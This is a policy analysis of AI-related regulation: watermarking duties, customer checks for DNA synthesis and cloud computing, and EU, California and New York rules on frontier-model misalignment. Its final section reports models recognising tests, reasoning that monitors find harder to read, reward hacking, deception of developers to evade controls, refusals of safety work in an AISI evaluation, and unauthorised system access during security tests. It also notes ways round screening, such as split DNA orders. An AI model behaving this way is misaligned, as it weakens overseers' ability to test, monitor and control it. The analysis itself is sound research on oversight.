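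Machine-readable marking distinguishes the two views a little better. For images, the techniques existed before the duty, as the cost hypothesis predicts. But EU legislators settled on the marking duty in late 2023, before any company had put a text watermark into a widely used product. Text watermarking existed in research papers and prototypes, so legislators gave companies more than two years to comply and added the feasibility clause in case it didn't work. This was a mild form of technology forcing, with text watermarking in a similar position to the catalytic converter in 1970.

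Labelling rules seem to have worked, at least in getting companies to mark AI-generated content. By December 2026, all 19 models listed in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* supported text watermarks, although six of the older ones may not apply them reliably when a user changes certain settings.

In California, politics motivated the law, and the state of the technology affected its start date. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill in January 2024, the month of the fake Biden calls and the Swift images. A bill usually takes longer than that to prepare, so those events may have helped it pass but probably didn't prompt it. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Becker's office, justifies the law mainly by the threat of election deepfakes and by scams that cost Americans over $1 billion a year. Maxwell's *California, European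 Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that, according to Becker, lawmakers also delayed the start to make sure the technical standards were practical. Even so, TechInformed quotes a finding in this year's amendment that "AI provenance technology is still developing", so California evidently did not wait for a fully mature mitigation.

The EU's stricter rule on synthetic content fits political demand better than mitigation cost. On 2 December 2026, the day the marking duty reached older systems, the EU also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark content. The ban came within a year of the Grok scandal, and visible victims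 helped produce this narrow, severe rule. The marking duty is broader and fairly lenient, and the low cost of marking content helped produce it.

### Who adds marks and who can read them

In a 2025 audit, Rijsbosch and colleagues made images with 50 popular generators and inspected the files, the documentation and any available code. They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 (38%), though some of these generators marked only certain images. Twelve used metadata and eight used invisible watermarks, including one that used both. Only four generators (8%) put a visible label on deepfakes that users couldn't remove, while another five used a visible label that users could remove.

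The audit took place before the EU's duty began, so it measured voluntary adoption and can't show how many companies now break the law. Most companies had not added marks without a mandate, despite the low cost. Among companies that ran their own models, eight of ten added a machine-readable mark, a much higher share than among the rest. Many of the others built apps on somebody else's model, and the original model's watermark often failed to carry over.

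Article 50 applies to finished systems, not to the models underneath them. Most of the apps that disclosed the source of their model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. A duty on those two developers might have covered many apps at once, but regulators have to pursue each app instead. Only three of the 40 providers whose location the researchers recorded were in the EU. The law still applies to foreign providers that serve European users, but checking and fining dozens of small companies abroad will be slow.

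A mark also has to be detectable. Nemecek and colleagues used a detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages, and it caught 39% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and between 56% and 59% at 400. It did little better than chance on computer code. These results are much weaker than the worked example above, partly because this version of SynthID-Text does not change the word probabilities. The test also used a simple detector, and the trained one that Google distributes may do better. Still, a text watermark can satisfy users who worry about quality because it is faint, which also makes it harder to detect.

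Few people can check text for a watermark. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Each developer that uses a text watermark has its own key, and there is no shared detector, so a reader who suspects a paragraph is AI-generated would have to ask each company separately. A provider could also switch the watermark off for code or short factual answers, where it does little good, without regulators or anyone else outside the company knowing.

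California also had trouble with detection tools. Two weeks after the law took effect, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* that some of the required tools were missing. The September amendment lets providers use a qualifying third-party tool instead of building one, which should make compliance cheaper.

Platforms are the other weak point. TikTok says it has tagged more than three billion items as AI-generated, according to TechSpot's *EU will require companies to label AI-generated content starting Sunday* (2026), but that total is hard to interpret without a count of the items it missed. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to let users inspect the hidden record. Most viewers won't see that record until platforms preserve and display it.

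### The price of less deception

Editing or sharing content can accidentally remove its marks, and people who want to deceive can remove them or use a tool that never adds them.

Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 fake images, choosing generators in the proportions of the 2025 audit, so that 380 carry a machine-readable mark. If half of those marks survive sharing, and platforms label half of the images that still have one, then 95 of the 1,000 images reach viewers with a label. Both 50% rates are invented, and the assumption about fraudsters is generous to labelling, since they have good reason to prefer generators that don't mark their images.

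Some of the other 905 might even become more convincing, because viewers who get used to seeing labels on AI images may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. But if every lightly edited holiday photo carries a label, people may stop reading them. Karen Massin of Google warned that the EU's rules might confuse the users they are meant to help. Google has an interest in lighter regulation, but the concern is reasonable.

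Labelling probably does more good where nobody is trying to deceive anyone. A newspaper can check where a picture came from before printing it, and a reader can learn that a striking landscape is artificial. Mitigation is cheap for these purposes, and the cost hypothesis explains fairly well why governments require it. Greatly reducing fraud and election deception would require marks from nearly every generator, including foreign ones and those built on downloadable models, along with platforms that preserve the marks and detectors that anyone can use. Adding the watermark is the cheapest part of that system and the part that the law has done most to secure.

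## Verifying the customers of AI, cloud computing and DNA synthesis

Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades, so the cost hypothesis predicts early rules requiring other sellers of risky services to do the same. Governments mostly have not made such rules. By December 2026, the United States had a binding policy on DNA synthesis for federally funded researchers, due to take full effect in October 2027. Its proposed rule for cloud companies had made no recorded progress since 2024, and AI developers still decided for themselves which users to verify.

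### What a check involves

In a thorough check, the seller identifies the customer, compares the name with sanctions lists, asks what the purchase is for, keeps a record, and reports suspicious cases to the authorities. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, points out that similar duties in other industries already help to prevent fraud, theft and support for terrorism. American companies may not do business with sanctioned people whatever they sell, but a company that never asks for proof of identity can easily miss them.

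A DNA supplier has an advantage over a bank because the order itself helps show whether the product could be dangerous. A laboratory sends the sequence it wants made, so software can first compare it with the sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins. The supplier needs to know fairly little about the customer unless there is a match, in which case an employee can ask whether the customer works somewhere with a good reason to study that virus or toxin.

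Companies that rent out computing power learn much less from an order, since the same chips can train a weather model or a model that breaks into networks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a check of the customer's identity, key staff and stated purpose, and of who ultimately owns or controls the company. It also describes a proposal by the researchers Egan and Heim that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could avoid the warnings by spreading the work across several providers. If the threshold were a million chip-hours and the first warning came at half of that, someone who rented 300,000 from each of four companies would pass the threshold without triggering a warning.

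Verifying who uses a finished model is even harder. As *Beyond Training* (2026) explains, the customers for large training runs are few, identifiable and committed for a long time, whereas a model receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs. The person behind a request may be using another company's app, and the model's developer may know only that company.

Checking a customer can add a much larger percentage to the price of a small sale than a large one, even when both sellers use the same software. To use invented figures, a $5,000 investigation of a company that wants to rent $10 million of computing power adds 0.05% to the price. A $5 check on a hobbyist who will spend $20 in a year adds 25%, and the hobbyist may well give up when asked for a passport.

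False alarms add to the cost of screening. If DNA suppliers received a million orders a year, ten of them malicious, and screening caught nine of the ten but also flagged 1% of honest orders, staff would have about 10,000 orders to review. Only about one in 1,100 of those would be malicious. At $50 a review, the total would be roughly $500,000, or 50 cents per order received. If screening flagged 5% of honest orders, the cost would rise to about $2.50 per order, and about 50,000 honest orders would be delayed. The cost therefore depends heavily on the screening's accuracy, though a careless seller can keep it near zero by ignoring the flags.

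### Synthetic DNA

The US government first issued guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, as a voluntary best practice. Companies turned it into industry standards and updated them in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Screening became a condition of federal funding only after President Biden's executive order on AI in 2023. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the details in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The framework required laboratories with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from compliant suppliers, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

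In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the order, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, notes in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

The new policy is stricter. Funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which have to verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers previously largely vouched for themselves, but the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both the screening software and the suppliers. New benchtop synthesis machines will have to block any job that approved software has not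 authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against their institution.

By these standards, screening was not fully mature before the policy. Many companies used it, but they had no agreed test of whether it worked. The policy commissions such a test, so the government is making screening more mature while also mandating it.

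Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy but found many gaps. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays several of their comments to the magazine *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could order many pieces below the 50-nucleotide limit from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that people can engineer a pathogen without synthesising its DNA from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time.

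The largest gap is that companies and individuals who take no federal money are exempt, so they can still buy from suppliers that do no screening. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, cites tests in which several US companies shipped fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking any questions. These tests show that some sellers skip the checks, but they don't measure how often dangerous orders get through across the market.

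Two bills in Congress would close much of this gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced one in February 2026. It would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* also lists among its provisions audits, a way to detect split orders while protecting privacy, and fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies. NTI wants the sponsors to merge this bill with a similar one in the House and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

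Large US DNA suppliers have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market, so the industry is not the main obstacle. They support it because they already pay for screening and lose sales to competitors that don't. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that a mandate could protect American companies from foreign ones, since a supplier that refused to screen would lose access to the world's largest market. Researchers who study policy sequencing expect companies that sell a mitigation to lobby this way, but these suppliers have asked for a mandate for years and have so far won a rule that covers only part of the market.

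Europe is no further ahead on DNA synthesis screening. When the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, it described national screening rules as divergent or absent. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the proposal would make screening, record-keeping and reporting mandatory for certain products. Britain issued voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in 2024. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules may spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

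### Rented computing power

The cloud rule began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, after hackers had used rented American servers to hide their attacks. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's AI order of 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security published both parts in January 2024 in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

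The public could comment until 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's legislative tracker *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step. Cloud companies therefore have no duty under this rule, almost six years after the first order.

Opponents objected that the proposal covered much more than the rental of AI chips. The law firm Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* reports that it extended to services that look up website addresses and networks that store copies of web pages close to users. Opponents also objected that it required audits and government approval of each company's checking programme, with civil and criminal penalties. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) came from a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, for which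 a fixed cost such as an annual audit is a much larger share of revenue than it is for Amazon or Microsoft.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed with the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American servers, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that flaws in the measures would make them ineffective. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the foundation's further objection that identity checks by cloud companies conflict with privacy law.

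These objections to the 2024 text are reasonable, but they are weaker when applied to customer checks in general. A rule limited to customers who rent thousands of advanced chips would affect few people, and providers usually know something about such large customers already. Commerce could have narrowed the rule and kept its cheapest and most useful part. It apparently did neither, which suggests that the proposal's cost doesn't fully explain the delay.

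One narrow rule is already binding. Since January 2026, companies that want to export certain AI chips to China or Macau have had to show, among other things, that the recipient will use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips (Federal Register, 2026). The general rule requiring American data centres to check their customers is still a proposal.

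Congress has worked on the same problem through export controls. A Chinese company barred from buying an advanced chip can still rent one, because the Commerce Department does not treat cloud services as exports. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 in January to let Commerce regulate remote access. The bill leaves Commerce to decide whether to require customer checks. A similar bill died in the Senate in 2024, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The new one was still awaiting passage in late June. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a milder bill, proposed by two House members that month, that would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily.

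### Access to powerful models

AI developers have voluntarily started to verify some users. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations to submit a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its most capable models through its programming interface. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security professionals more help with tasks that its models might otherwise refuse.

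Verifying customers can lower the mitigation cost. A developer that can't tell a hospital's security team from a criminal has to refuse both or help both. If it verifies the hospital, it can keep strict safeguards for everyone else and still sell the hospital a useful product. This gives developers a commercial reason to check customers, whereas most companies that make image generators had no such reason to label pictures. But developers choose which models to cover and how much proof to require, and they can drop the checks if a competitor attracts customers by not checking them.

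Verifying a customer's identity also reveals little about the customer's intentions. An employee of a legitimate laboratory can pass every check and then misuse the model, and a criminal can buy a verified account. Developers can monitor requests for misuse, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, which discusses monitoring by cloud companies, questions whether this would be legally and commercially viable on the necessary scale, even with methods that protect privacy. Checks at the point of sale don't cover people who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

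| Measure | Latest status | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US DNA screening policy | Binding as a condition of funding; fully in force from October 2027 | Federally funded life scientists and the companies that supply them |
| US Senate and House bills on DNA screening | Not passed | Suppliers, including those with only private customers |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed | Sellers of listed biotechnology products |
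| British DNA guidance | Voluntary | DNA suppliers |
| US cloud customer rule | Proposed in 2024, not adopted | Cloud companies with foreign customers |
| US chip export rule | Binding | Exporters of certain AI chips to China and Macau |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House, not by the Senate | Remote users of export-controlled chips |
| Verified access to AI models | Voluntary | Users whom the developer chooses to check |

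### Why labels came sooner

China and California required labels on some synthetic media within about two years of the first deepfakes. In the United States, 13 years passed between the first guidance on DNA screening and the order that made screening a condition of funding, and the current version of that requirement will take full effect 17 years after the guidance. Labeling and screening were both fairly cheap from early on, so cost alone can't explain the difference in timing.

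The DNA policy is also stricter for the people it covers. A provider of generative AI in the EU has to mark content only as far as is technically feasible, while an American university can lose its federal funding over one researcher's purchase. Under the cost hypothesis, earlier rules should also be stricter, but here they are more lenient.

Privacy concerns explain part of the delay for cloud computing. Unlike labelling a picture, checking customers requires a company to collect documents from everyone, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. Privacy explains much less of the delay for DNA synthesis, because most buyers are laboratories that order in their institution's name and have little reason to hide their identity.

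Fear of losing customers to foreign competitors also explains the cloud computing case better than the DNA case. The proposed cloud rule covered foreign customers, who can rent from a provider in another country. Established DNA suppliers, by contrast, think a universal rule would help them compete. But rivalry with China also produced the 369 votes for the Remote Access Security Act, so it leads Congress to support restrictions as well as oppose them.

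The definition of mitigation cost can fairly be read to include lost privacy and lost sales, which would make the cost of cloud checks higher than it looks. The cost hypothesis may then fit the 2024 proposal, but it still doesn't fit DNA synthesis, where leading suppliers already bear the cost and want all other suppliers to bear it too.

Changes of government did more damage to DNA screening. Both administrations wanted screening, but the Biden framework lasted only about a year before President Trump ordered its replacement, and researchers then waited 18 months for the new policy. The executive branch can attach conditions to its own grants fairly quickly, but the next president can change them just as quickly. Requiring every supplier to screen would take an act of Congress, and Hopkins identifies gridlock there as a main difficulty despite support from both parties. The EU could require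 labelling more easily because legislators were already negotiating the AI Act and could add the requirement to it.

Labelling also had visible victims, while people don't know whether they will be victims of a synthetic virus. But Hopkins attributes the growing interest in DNA screening partly to biosecurity incidents, as well as to national security concerns, so the American policy isn't a clear example of regulation without a frightening event.

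Kingdon's account of policy windows fits the history of DNA synthesis screening better than the cost hypothesis does. Specialists had a workable, affordable screening method by 2010, but it remained voluntary for 13 years. The executive order that made it a condition of funding was about AI, and officials presented the 2024 framework as a way to manage AI's risks in biology. There is no evidence in the record that screening had suddenly become cheaper.

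## Misalignment of frontier models

With misalignment, unlike DNA screening, lawmakers have acted before a reliable fix exists. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that cover it, although nobody can yet show that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) is free of misalignment.

The cost hypothesis predicts weak rules or none where mitigation is expensive or immature. An immature mitigation may not work however much anyone spends on it. Whether mitigating misalignment is expensive or immature depends on the failure a developer is trying to fix.

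### How developers align and test a model

Much alignment work takes place in training. A developer shows people, or another AI model, pairs of answers and asks which is better. A separate reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices, usually with the formula

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the judge prefers A. The developer then trains the main model to write answers with high scores. Some developers, including Anthropic, also write down principles and have a model judge answers against them, which reduces the need for human ratings. Either way, training rewards whatever the judge rates highly. An honest model and a model that has learned to look honest can get the same score, so the score doesn't measure alignment.

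Evaluators put models into situations where they could misbehave. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had four frontier models act as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues report no confirmed sabotage in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, although two of the models often refused to help with safety-related work. UK AISI calls predicting what models will do when they have a chance to misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem".

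Part of the difficulty is statistical. If an evaluator runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A thousand tests without a failure rule out rates above 0.3%. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take three million such tests, and a model that fails once in a million requests would still fail 100 times a day, on average, if it handled 100 million requests a day.

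The formula also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Anthropic researchers found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to recognise a test without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool they used to find these cases. One language model turns the numbers inside Claude into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible. This training does not check whether the descriptions are true, so the researchers compared their findings with those of other methods.

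This tool comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on explaining neural networks completely, but now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

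These tools are becoming more important because a simpler method is becoming less effective. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The same level of oversight can therefore cost more as models improve.

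A regulator who wanted a performance standard would probably base it on benchmarks, the standardized tests researchers use to compare models. Benchmark scores are the nearest equivalent to a car's emissions in grams per mile. But *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, which found that many safety benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. A developer could meet a standard based on one of those benchmarks by releasing a more capable model.

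### Known failures

Researchers can already measure some kinds of misalignment well enough to work on them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wanted). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents shared their results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

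The researchers scored each attempt by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that went from 60% to 80% on a benchmark would have closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap they closed on each. With two benchmarks, closing 64% of the gap on one and 16% on the other gives a score of √(0.64 × 0.16) = 32%. Closing none of the gap on any one benchmark gives a score of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on a single test.

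For all ten failures, the agents' leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, which is a reason to avoid any law that names a single test for developers to pass.

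The agents were cheap to run, at about $4 an hour each, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the training hardware. The researchers paid 28 human experts $150 an hour each, up to a maximum of $1,200 for eight hours, to propose ideas for seven of the failures. In every case the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is biased toward the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

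The safety tax seems to have been small, but the researchers measured only part of it. They disqualified any method that clearly reduced performance in mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions. They could have missed damage to other abilities.

In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The winning attempt used about 2,400 examples, while one published training pipeline used roughly 300,000.

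Released models may still have a known failure even when a cheap fix exists. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains of reward hacking in OpenAI's newest model. This is one commentator's impression. Reward hacking is one of the ten failures that Chen's agents reduced in a small model.

### Failures without a benchmark

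The agents could make progress only because they had a score to improve. As Chen and colleagues point out, some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which makes each experiment slow. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

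Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, makes a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. If he is right, good results on today's models are weak evidence about the models that worry people most.

Without a score, someone has to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make that judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

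On these pairs, Baig's group estimates that human researchers would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so 60% is only about two standard deviations above chance. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On the full set, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

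Before the discussions and the filtering, the human researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. Some had misread a proposal, but others disagreed about how well a technique would work. A mature mitigation has an agreed test of whether it works, but experts in this field often can't agree on which experiments to run.

Mitigation is cheap and improving for failures that researchers can measure, but immature for the rest. Nobody can estimate the cost of preventing failures that nobody has identified, unless the method is to not build the models at all.

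### What the laws require

The EU imposes the broadest duties. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, providers of such models, including open-source ones, have had to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

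A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Every signatory must assess certain risks, including loss of control. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and agree not to proceed with a model that exceeds that level. This resembles a performance standard, but each company sets its own limit and does much of the measuring.

In February 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* compared governments on 15 such measures, including risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. By its count, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety. American states have since filled some of the gap.

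California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Illinois has its own law, SB 315, which starts in 2027.

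New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it uses the same language for the duty to publish a framework. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives the act's thresholds and reporting deadlines. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

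According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, one kind of incident developers must report is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They don't have to report this form of misalignment if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

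New York is also preparing to enforce the act. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Under the provision in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Although this is formally a prohibition, a company can avoid it by filing the statement and paying its required share.

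| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it requires | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Evaluate models, mitigate risks, report incidents | Procedural duty; the duty to mitigate has no set level |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Set risk limits and stay within them | Procedural duty, with limits that companies choose |
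| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Disclosure and procedural duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, plus registration | Disclosure and procedural duty |
| US federal bills and drafts | Not law | Would set national rules and could override state ones | None yet |
| FTC inquiry | Under way | Answer demands for documents and testimony | No specific duty to reduce misalignment |

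Much of the federal debate has been about whether states may regulate AI at all. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. More recent proposals would set national rules and override state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses Anthropic's leaked draft of a variation on a bill called the Frontier Act. The draft would have displaced so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than passing nothing.

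Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has used its existing powers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on matters including safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive practices, so it creates no duty to align a model, but it could make companies more careful about what they claim in a published safety framework.

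### Why the duties are procedural

The binding duties in the table all require disclosure or procedures, as the cost hypothesis predicts for an immature mitigation. But the hypothesis predicts less well whether rules exist. Binding law in the EU and California covers misalignment, while the general American rule on checking cloud customers, a much cheaper measure, is still a proposal. Timing is harder to judge, because researchers discussed misalignment decades before any AI system was capable enough to make it dangerous.

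Without an agreed test for alignment, a developer ordered to prove that its model is aligned would not know what to measure, which is a good reason to choose procedural duties. Lack of evidence has also counted against stricter bills. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he objected in part that it addressed risks nobody had yet observed.

New York's experience shows that lawmakers can go further without an agreed test. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes the version enacted in December 2025 as prohibiting deployments that posed a risk of critical harm. Courts can apply such a rule without a numerical measure, as they do when deciding whether a driver took reasonable care. A later amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced that version. Its statement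 of intent stresses transparency and accepts that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

The maximum fines also fell by 90%. *Guide to the RAISE Act*, written before the governor signed the bill, lists them as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. They are now $1 million and $3 million. The missing test may explain why the prohibition disappeared, but it can't explain the lower fines, because a late incident report is equally easy to prove whatever the fine. Pressure from developers, or fear of driving them out of the state, is a likelier reason. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

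The immaturity of alignment research therefore explains what type of duty a government imposes better than it explains how weakly the government enforces it. This matters for forecasting because a convincing test of alignment would make a performance standard possible but would not remove opposition to it.

The rival view, that politics overrides cost, predicts weak rules until a frightening event and possibly very strict ones afterwards. A minor version of such an event occurred in 2026. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In August, AISI reported that during its own tests Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. In both cases the testers had deliberately switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

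Since then, politicians and regulators have paid more attention, but no strict rule has followed. In September, New York's governor said that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Such a requirement would be stricter than anything in the table, since a company either has a working switch or it doesn't. But four months is too short to reject the political explanation, and nobody is known to have died in these incidents.

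### Whether procedural duties produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* defends procedural duties as a way to get the evidence that stricter rules would need. Uncertainty about a risk can be a reason to postpone limits on what developers may do, but it is also a reason to start requiring documents and reports, because otherwise the uncertainty will remain. In early 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers and regulators learned little from the episode.

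Companies may have a reason not to look for problems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* points out that lawyers commonly advise firms to avoid writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A duty to document risks removes the option of staying silent. Carelessness also becomes riskier for a developer if the public and the courts can compare its records with those of other companies.

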